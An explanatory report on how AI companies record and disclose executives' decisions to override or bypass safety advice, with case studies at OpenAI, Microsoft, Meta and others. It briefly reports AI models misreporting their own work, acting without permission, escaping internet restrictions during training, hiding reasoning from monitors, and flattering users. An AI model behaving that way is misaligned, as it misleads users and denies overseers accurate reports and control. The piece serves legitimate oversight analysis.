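# Recording and disclosing decisions by AI company leaders to override safety recommendations

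## Who gives safety advice, who decides, and what counts as an override

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), employ staff to judge whether a new model could cause grave harm, either in the hands of a malicious user or by acting on its own. These staff advise executives, who decide whether to train or release the model. An executive who goes ahead against their formal advice has overridden a safety recommendation. The company may record the override, report it to its board, or disclose it to a regulator or the public. If it does none of these, outsiders would have no easy way of finding out.

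The rules for giving and rejecting such advice are mostly in frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on severe risks from their most capable ("frontier") models. Each framework sets out how the developer will test for those risks, which results should cause alarm, and what protections it wants in place before going further. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar documents within a few months, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 companies that have adopted such frameworks since Anthropic did. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, though Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still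 describes itself as voluntary.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example of these documents. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research, and it focuses on harms that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It sets two capability thresholds for each area. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

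### From test to release

Under OpenAI's framework, staff run automated tests on each new covered model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company. The SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, and it can first ask for deeper study, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory trials by outside evaluators.

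If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG reviews a second document, the Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. Its recommendation goes to the chief executive or their designee, who makes the final decision.

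OpenAI's chief executive answers to the board. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), chaired by Zico Kolter, oversees the company's safety decisions. The committee can demand reports and review executives' decisions, which the board can reverse. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

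Formally, the advisers are less independent of the person they advise than the diagram suggests. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the SAG to one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. There is also a dispute over who does the testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

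The chain is also changing. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first drawn up in 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, names the same two bodies. A model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before it is released to the public. However, the wording about the advisers is looser, since the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG. Read literally, this allows the company to make a determination that the SAG never sees.

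At Anthropic, an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) oversees compliance with the RSP. Every three to six months the company publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall danger from its models and gives the company's reasons for going ahead with them. Instead of a nonprofit parent, Anthropic has the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can appoint members of its board. As quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic originally said the trust would have five trustees, who would elect a majority of the board within four years.

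The two companies use different titles, but each has people who test, someone who advises or checks, an executive who can decide to proceed, and a body above the executive that may look at the result.

### Override, bypass, breach and amendment

In a hypothetical case, an AI company's safety lead advises the chief executive to delay a new model's release by six weeks so that the company can finish testing the filters that stop the model from helping with weapons. The chief executive reads the advice, disagrees, and releases the model on schedule, and no harm follows.

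If a company's policy leaves the final decision to the chief executive, a chief executive who rejects the safety lead's advice is making an authorised override and breaks no rule. The policy allows for such disagreements, though the press and staff may well call the override a violation. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the chief executive makes the go or no-go decision and may accept whatever risk remains. An authorised override should leave two conflicting documents, the advice and the decision.

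A company bypasses safety review if its chief executive releases a model before the safety lead has reported, or if a product team labels the model a minor update so that nobody sends it for review. Because there is no advice to reject, even a complete record of overrides would not include the bypass. The evidence of a bypass is a missing document, which is much harder to notice than one that criticizes the release.

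Under OpenAI's rules, what counts as a bypass is a little unusual. Leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, so that the group cannot delay a release by failing to reach a view (the framework's word is "filibuster"). Releasing a model without an SAG opinion is therefore allowed, but releasing one without the tests and the Capabilities Report would be a bypass. It would probably also be a bypass for a team to decide privately that the framework did not apply to its model, since the SAG decides that in doubtful cases.

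Noncompliance is a breach of the company's own published policy, regardless of what anyone advised. Suppose a company's policy forbids release until the filter tests are complete. A chief executive who releases before then has breached the policy, even if the safety lead agreed.

Under real frameworks, whether a release is an override or noncompliance can depend on what the executive believed. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If the SAG finds the safeguards inadequate, and the chief executive reads the finding but judges them adequate and releases the model, that looks like an override, because the framework gives the chief executive the final judgment. If the chief executive agrees that they are inadequate and releases the model anyway, it is hard to see how the release complies, although a lawyer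 might point to the chief executive's power to accept "any residual risks". Outsiders could tell the two releases apart only from a written statement of the chief executive's reasons.

Most known noncompliance is more routine than this. In 2024 Anthropic listed on its policy page where it had fallen short of the first RSP (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and none of them involved one person overruling another.

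The remaining event is a change of policy. For example, Anthropic responded to the late tests by extending the interval from three months to six, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. That may be a good reason, but under the new policy a test that comes in three days past the third month is no longer late, so there is nothing to report.

Anthropic made a much larger amendment on 24 February 2026, with version 3.0 of the RSP. Earlier versions described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Readers took that as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 dropped the promise. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful rivals went on, the rivals would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Williams and Freund point out that the old promise let the company lower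 its protections if competitors failed to match them, so it was always weaker than it sounded. Even so, a model release that would have raised the question of a broken promise in January would instead call for an explanation in a Risk Report in March.

Amendments are frequent. Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The company publishes them with a log of changes, so amendments are the easiest of the four events for an outsider to see. They may also be the easiest to overlook, because they appear as document updates and need not concern a particular model. An amendment can itself be an override. At OpenAI, the SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, which leadership accepts or rejects as it would any other. A chief executive could reject the advisers' view of the rules once and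 avoid a dispute over each later release.

Frameworks also contain provisions that let a company loosen its requirements without amending the framework. The main one concerns marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already create. If a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protections, OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. The invented chief executive could invoke such a clause to justify releasing on schedule. If the conditions held, the release would comply with the policy but would still be an override, because the safety lead had advised the delay.

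### Having to record a decision and having to get consent

A veto gives someone other than the chief executive the power to stop a release. A duty to record doesn't change who holds that power, but it requires the chief executive, or the company, to write down the advice, the decision, who made it and why. If the safety lead in the invented example held a veto, the model would wait six weeks, or until the safety lead changed their mind. Under a duty to record, the model would still be released on the planned day, with a written record of the decision.

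The SAG has no veto. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the nonprofit's assessment of the large developers, recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the group, which would give the SAG something close to a veto. That would be a far bigger change than requiring leadership to explain its overrides, but the two proposals are easy to confuse because both sound like taking safety advice seriously.

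A board's power to reverse a decision works as a late veto. The board can use it only if it hears about the decision while reversal would still have an effect, so it depends on a record of the decision. The exact strength of the SSC's power is somewhat unclear. The 2025 framework speaks of reviewing decisions and, where necessary, reversing them. The *Sept 2026 update* (2026) from Not For Private Gain, a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes the committee as "supposedly" holding an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a model's release. Under a right of approval, a model could not be released until the committee approved it, whereas under a power of review the release would go ahead unless the committee intervened.

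Anthropic's one real consent requirement in this area is that the board and the LTBT must approve the Risk Report if the company's case for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could, with little added burden, also require board approval before deploying any model above a certain capability level.

There is a serious argument for requiring leaders to explain overrides rather than prohibiting them. Anthropic came to think that its old rules gave it a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly protections or even a pause. An adviser whose "no" halts a lucrative launch might face similar pressure before writing the advice down, though this is an inference, since Anthropic's argument concerned thresholds. However, Williams and Freund observe that a company that releases a model after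 publishing a report calling the risk unacceptably high will not provoke the reaction that breaking a promise to pause would. The company has less to lose by keeping an honest record, but for the same reason the record may do less to restrain it.

### Who finds out

In the six-week case nothing went wrong, so there is no victim to complain and no investigator to ask for the files. The good outcome does not show that the chief executive was right. If releasing early carried a 1% chance of disaster, about 99 of every 100 such releases would still end without one. Unless someone writes the disagreement down and passes it on, only the two people who had it will know about it.

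A record of an override could reach four audiences, from narrowest to widest: people with access to the company's internal files, the board (or, at Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust), the regulator and the public. Even the internal files may have more readers than expected. OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material, and Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff who hold its regular clearance.

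A duty to explain a decision does not automatically require a company to disclose that someone advised against it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, commits it to documenting why a model's risks are acceptable, with the SAG's recommendations as one input. A company can give a full and truthful justification of that kind without mentioning that its safety lead wanted six more weeks.

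For each audience, the first question is whether the chief executive would have waited the six weeks, or some of them, knowing beforehand that this audience would learn of the override. The second is whether the knowledge helps anyone once the model is out, such as a board that has now seen the same executive reject such advice five times, or an investigator looking into a later accident. The answers can differ, because a sealed file that nobody expects to open will hardly affect the chief executive's decision but may still be the most useful thing the investigator finds.

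## Cases in which AI companies went ahead against or without safety advice

No known case involving a leading model is as clear as the six-week example, in which a safety lead advises delay in writing and the chief executive decides in writing to release. Journalists, former staff and lawyers have partly reconstructed a few episodes, most of them at OpenAI. OpenAI's people have leaked and testified a great deal, so its larger share of these episodes is only weak evidence that it behaves worse than its rivals.

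Five questions apply to each case: what someone advised or the rules required, who decided, what was written down, who found out and when, and what happened next.

### Microsoft's Bing test in India, 2022

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful new models before their first release. According to Microsoft, the two companies agreed on capability thresholds that would trigger a review. GPT-4 went through the process, as Microsoft says, but some members of the public used the model before it was reviewed.

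In late 2022 Microsoft tested a chatbot in its Bing search engine on users in India. Some of these tests used an early version of GPT-4 and had not yet been reviewed by the safety board. OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023. On 23 November 2022 one user complained on Microsoft's support forum that the chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft skipped the review that the rules required for its GPT-4 test in India, and it may also have gone against OpenAI's advice. OpenAI reportedly advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, according to *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, an article in the Indian outlet Madhyamam. The article summarises an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker in April 2026, so the claim about advice is second-hand. The missing review is much better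 established.

Microsoft's account has changed. In February 2023, after Futurism ran a story on the forum posts, a spokesperson seemed to confirm that the company had tested the chatbot earlier. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had run the India test without the safety board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's models. After looking further, the company said that Bing had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, that the board had not reviewed them beforehand, and that approval came later. This is the only case here in which the company admitted bypassing a safety review, and it did so about a year and a half after the event. Microsoft did not say who had made the decision.

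OpenAI's board learned of the test by accident. According to the New Yorker, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, chief executive Sam Altman briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. As the director Tasha McCauley left the meeting, an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at the company, told the magazine that the matter "just was kind of completely ignored".

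In a related dispute the same winter, Altman told the board that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Toner had asked for proof. A sceptical director can ask to see the document that records an approval, but the India test had no such document, and a director would have had to know about the test already to ask why there was none.

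Microsoft opened the new Bing to a wider group of users in February 2023, and it soon told a New York Times columnist that it was in love with him. The Indian complaints had described similar behaviour more than two months earlier, so a review that considered them might well have caught it. Accounts differ on whether the India test had consequences for anyone at OpenAI. It was one of the red flags that led the board to fire Altman in November 2023, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. In March 2024, after Altman had returned, OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review. According to that summary, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about product safety.

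OpenAI never published the law firm's full findings. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this claim "an absolute, outright lie".

### GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers' opinion, 2023

The second case concerns whether a review was needed at all. In November 2023, OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, has testified that Altman told her the company's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Techyes (2026) reported that when she was asked in a video deposition whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel. Hagey had reported in 2025 that the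 company's top lawyer denied saying this. The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

The court saw the deposition in spring 2026, during the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Murati testified under oath and from first-hand knowledge, so her account is much stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation. However, she runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, as Futurism's *Under Oath* noted, and she had fallen out with Altman. She described her criticism as "completely management related". Her broader complaint was that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

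Other versions of the story should be treated with more caution. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Piedmont Exedra reported that Molo put this to an expert witness, David Schizer, who said that, assuming it was true, a board could not accept such conduct. Molo's claim is an allegation, and Murati's answer about the legal department does not prove it. According to a Sarkari Forms report on McCauley's deposition, Altman made the false claim about GPT-4 Turbo "before its launch in India". The India test took place about a year before GPT-4 Turbo came out, so either McCauley or the reporter seems to have confused two episodes.

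If Murati is right, Altman gave a false reason for not asking for the safety board's advice, which makes this an alleged attempt to bypass the board rather than a rejection of its advice. It would have been easy to prevent with a rule that any exemption from review must cite a dated, signed opinion. Someone would have had to produce the opinion, and by Kwon's reported account there wasn't one.

Murati, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, began documenting Altman's conduct. Sutskever and like-minded colleagues compiled some seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents, including images taken with a phone, apparently to avoid detection on company devices. According to the copy of the New Yorker article on Readwise, he sent the final memos to other directors as disappearing messages, and they alleged that Altman had deceived executives and directors about internal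 safety protocols. The board acted on this secret, one-sided record by firing Altman, but he returned within days.

Musk's lawyers used the trial testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury found for OpenAI, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported. Those claims concerned the nonprofit mission and the money, so the verdict did not settle whether Murati's account of the safety board was true. Press accounts give far more of Murati's side of the GPT-4 Turbo exchange than of Altman's.

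### GPT-4o's week of testing, 2024

GPT-4o, announced on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first major launch since it adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In July, the Washington Post, citing unnamed employees, reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. It also reported that the company had sent out invitations to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. "We basically failed at the process," one of the employees said.

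OpenAI's spokeswoman replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the preparedness team told the paper that the week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the company was rethinking how it did them.

The Wall Street Journal added in September that safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. It also reported that a later analysis found the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. In the system card (a developer's published summary of a model's tests), released in August, about three months after the launch, OpenAI rated the model "medium" for persuasion and low in the other tracked areas. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed the release of models rated medium, so the release seems to have complied with the policy even if the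 Journal's account is right.

Nobody has reported that GPT-4o's testers recommended delay, and without such a recommendation there was no override. This pattern may be more worrying than an override, because a deadline that shortens testing changes the advice before it reaches executives, who can then follow it in good conscience. A log of rejected recommendations would have had no entry for GPT-4o. To be useful, it would also have needed to record when leadership set the launch date, how much time the testers asked for and how much they got.

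Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together ran the team working on how to control much more capable future systems, left OpenAI in the same week as the launch. Leike accused the company of neglecting its "safety culture and processes" for "shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He was describing a long disagreement with leadership and did not single out GPT-4o. By the end of the month, OpenAI had announced the Safety and Security Committee, whose leaders at first included Altman. In July, five US senators wrote to Altman asking about the company's safety commitments.

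In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about this, a company spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. A former employee told the newsletter that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised". Such silos make it hard for staff to notice when a procedure is bypassed, let alone report it.

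### The flattering update, April 2025

The fourth case is the closest to an override that the company itself has described. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and validated anger and doubts. Users noticed within a couple of days, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

On 2 May OpenAI published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Before a release, in-house experts chat with the new model to catch problems that automated tests miss. Some of them had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests looked good and a small group of users had liked the new version in trials. OpenAI wrote that it had to choose between withholding the update because of the testers' subjective impressions and launching it because of the test and trial results. It chose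 to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account includes the warning, the decision against it and the reason, which is most of what belongs in an override record. It doesn't identify the person responsible, because it attributes every decision to "we". OpenAI also wrote it for the public, after the company knew the outcome and millions of users had seen it. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have written any of it down if users had enjoyed the flattery.

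The testers' unease was not a safety recommendation, because they had not formally advised delay or named sycophancy as the problem. The update had also passed the company's pre-release safety tests, which did not cover sycophancy. A reporting rule limited to formal recommendations would therefore not have covered the testers' warning, which turned out to be correct, but a rule covering every tester's sense that something was off would produce so many records that nobody would read them. OpenAI took a middle course, promising to treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics looked good, and to have someone explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each release.

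### GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026

In September 2026 a safety test did stop a release. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex.

GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not identify, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had and had not done. It had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a hard task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, presented this as a trade-off between persistence and restraint. She said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according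 to Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI plans to find out what caused the regression and keep refining the underlying model, which could feed into later versions of GPT-6.

OpenAI's decision not to release the model is weaker evidence about overrides than it looks. The company has said that it chose not to release the model, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026), but not whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended against release, whether anyone argued for going ahead, or who made the final decision. Commercial and safety considerations also agreed more than they usually do, since customers have little use for an agent that misreports its own work. A launch in October would have been awkward in any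 case, because OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny. On 20 September an agent based on a different model had got round its internet restrictions during a training run, and the company had paused much of the work on its most capable models.

A few weeks earlier OpenAI had slowed GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor, without stopping it. On 7 August it said that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Business Today quoted Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that the time needed to meet the requirements was "how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". OpenAI has since described a new alignment evaluation that can block a model such as Astra from internal use. The company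 released GPT-6 Astra in September with extra protections. Safety staff changed the conditions and the date, which is probably what successful advice usually does, although this outcome is the least likely to make news.

### Who gives the advice at OpenAI now

Determining whether leaders overrode their safety staff requires knowing who the safety staff are, and at OpenAI this has changed repeatedly. In May 2024 the company dissolved the superalignment team, which Leike and Sutskever led. It had publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by the time of the promise, but people who worked on or with the team told The New Yorker that it got between 1% and 2%. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for commercial work. The company later closed its AGI readiness team. In February 2026 it disbanded the mission alignment team, moved the members to other jobs and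 made its leader "chief futurist" (Ropek 2026, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*).

OpenAI's preparedness team mattered most for safety recommendations, because it assessed catastrophic risks and designed the measures against them. Whether OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026 is disputed, but the two sides disagree more about what to call the new arrangement than about what it is. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports a spokesperson's statement that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. The Financial Times had described the same work as divided among senior staff in existing teams. When OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February to run preparedness, Altman said that the hire would help him "sleep better tonight". Scandinaro has since moved to work on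 the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

Several of the people who would have reported problems to the company's leaders have also left. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems before Jain, left in July, when the company merged safety work back into research. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

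In favour of the change, TNW reasonably argues that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that specialists who sit with the engineers may catch problems sooner. OpenAI also slowed Astra in August, after the reported reorganisation. But the change makes decisions harder to trace. If a biology specialist inside a product team raises a concern and the team's manager settles it, no recommendation goes to the Safety Advisory Group, so no executive has to reject one. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made the decision to slow Astra.

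Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that they were accused of sharing such information with an outside review group, among others, without following the proper procedures. Balesni said the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI answered that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*.

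The three dismissed researchers addressed their open letter to the board, the Safety and Security Committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. These bodies would handle an override inside the company, but the researchers were writing from outside it. There isn't enough public information to judge who is right about the dismissals. Either way, the letter's claim that former colleagues are now afraid to speak matters for any system that depends on staff putting disagreement in writing.

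David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, resigned at about the same time and published a critical essay in The Atlantic. He argued that the company fixes problems only after they emerge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He criticized the company's general approach and did not describe a particular rejected recommendation.

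### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

The clearest override at another company concerns harm to children, which frontier frameworks do not cover. In January 2026 Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that New Mexico had filed in a lawsuit. They became public because a prosecutor could compel Meta to produce them. According to the filing, Meta's child-safety staff had objected to AI companions capable of romantic and sexual conversation, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had approved minors' access to them and rejected stronger controls. Meta replied that the state had chosen documents selectively, and that they showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users. If the state's reading is right, the case includes specialist advice, a named decision-maker and written evidence from the time, all of which the OpenAI cases lack.

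CNN reported in January 2026 that Musk had been unhappy with restrictions on the image generator of Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left around that time. CNN relied on an unnamed source for Musk's views, and it is unclear whether anyone had given formal advice. The best-known complaint about Google is that it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety tests. That complaint is about disclosure and does not suggest that an executive rejected advice.

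No Anthropic executive is publicly known to have released a model against the recommendation of the company's safety staff. In mid-August 2026, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that by November some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were saying privately that unreleased models were too dangerous to release, and that some insiders wanted new training to stop. The sources described internal models that concealed their reasoning or gave human monitors misleading explanations, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026) reported that staff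 also accused management of putting the race ahead of safety. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The disagreement over whether to stop training could be the most important, because if a company kept training against the formal advice of its safety staff, there would be no release to draw attention to the override. But the employees who said training should stop were speaking anonymously to a reporter, which is not the same as a safety group advising the chief executive. It is not publicly known whether any of them formally recommended this to management.

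### The cases side by side

None of the five main cases has been shown to be an override in the strict sense. The April 2025 update is an admitted override of an informal warning. The India test is an admitted bypass, and it would also be an override in the looser sense if OpenAI did advise against it. The other two releases involve a disputed exemption and a compressed schedule.

None of the five cases became public through a formal override record. Former staff, journalists and litigation revealed the first three. The company described the last two itself, one after users complained and the other after a newspaper had the story.

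The table cannot include overrides that stayed secret, or cases in which an executive privately took safety advice and, for instance, delayed a launch by a month. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate how often AI companies reject safety recommendations, and the table's low count is not evidence that they rarely do.

| | Bing test in India, 2022 | GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
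|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was advised or required | Joint safety board review; OpenAI reportedly advised against the test | Joint safety board review, if the model needed one | Preparedness tests; no known advice to delay | Some expert testers found the behaviour slightly off | Model fell short in internal safety tests; formal advice not public |
| Who decided | Microsoft; individual unknown | Altman allegedly claimed an exemption | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI; individual unnamed | OpenAI; individual unnamed |
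| What was written down | No known waiver; a user's forum complaint | No known legal opinion; Sutskever's private memos on Altman | System card, about three months after launch | Public explanation, a week after release | Public statements; no recommendation published |
| Who learned, and when | An OpenAI director, by chance; the wider public by 2024 | Murati at the time; the public from 2025 | The public, in July 2024 | Users within days | The public, before the planned launch |
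| What followed | Later approval; wider Bing launch; possible factor in Altman's firing | Altman fired and reinstated; trial verdict did not settle the point | Senators' letter; OpenAI said it was rethinking its tests | Update withdrawn; new launch rules | Model shelved; OpenAI to investigate the cause |
| Strength of evidence | Company admission | Sworn testimony | Unnamed staff; company denies cutting corners | Company admission | Company statement |
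| True override? | Bypass; override only if the reported advice is confirmed | Alleged attempt at a bypass | No | Yes, of an informal warning | No |
| How it came to light | Former staff and journalists | Journalists and litigation | Staff speaking to journalists | Company's account, after users complained | Newspaper report and company statement |

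## What executives must write down when they reject safety advice

None of the known cases produced a formal override record, and the next one might not either under the current rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies require safety staff to put their assessments in writing, but neither appears to require an executive who rejects the advice to respond in writing.

### OpenAI's paper trail

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the file on a new model starts with the Capabilities Report. The company decides in advance which test scores count as signs of a dangerous capability, and staff add any observations that should affect how the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the results. The SAG doesn't have to follow the scores. It can decide that a test was badly designed or that a model is more capable than its score suggests, so its reasoning matters as much as the scores.

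A tester's doubts would most naturally go in the Safeguards Report, which describes the protections and should also list "any notable limitations with the information provided". In the six-week example, the unfinished filter tests are one such limitation.

The SAG then sends leadership a recommendation with its rationale. Under the framework, the group should keep its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". A group that wanted a six-week delay might therefore ask for two weeks, or for a narrower release, and the record would understate its disagreement with leadership. Dissent within the group could also go unrecorded, because nothing requires a note of who dissented when the chair decides.

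The decision then passes to the chief executive. Three passages in the framework come close to requiring reasons for a rejection:

- OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the SAG, and the SAG's "decision and reasoning". That covers the advice and leaves out the response to it.
- For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish its "reasoning for the deployment decision" and any other context that was decisive. This is the nearest thing to a duty to explain an override. But advice against a release is hardly what decided the company to release, so the company could leave it out. The company may also summarise or redact what it publishes, and the promise doesn't reach an override about training.
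- Leadership's decisions are to be "informed by" the SAG's recommendations. An executive can satisfy that by reading them.

So the framework doesn't require leadership to record why it rejected the SAG's advice.

The file contains even less when leadership uses its power to decide without the SAG, because there is no group decision to document. Leaders also control the SAG's membership, so a file with no disagreements might mean that the advice was always good or that they had appointed people who tended to agree with leadership.

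For models at the High threshold, OpenAI's framework requires fuller records of changes to the company's systems than of a chief executive's decision to reject the SAG's advice. Staff must authorise, document, test and approve every modification to those systems. Changes to critical infrastructure should have more than one approver, and the company must keep comprehensive records and a way to restore the previous state.

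### A later framework and an unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* improves on this in some respects. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it must justify the decision in writing and include foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It must also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

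However, the justification draws on the SAG's advice only "as available and appropriate", and the document has no rule for cases where the two conflict. It makes two companies responsible for legal compliance, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union. It refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail on who decides about deployment, but that appendix has the gap already described. When OpenAI makes a material change to the governance framework, it must publish its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't have to explain a decision to reject advice given under the framework.

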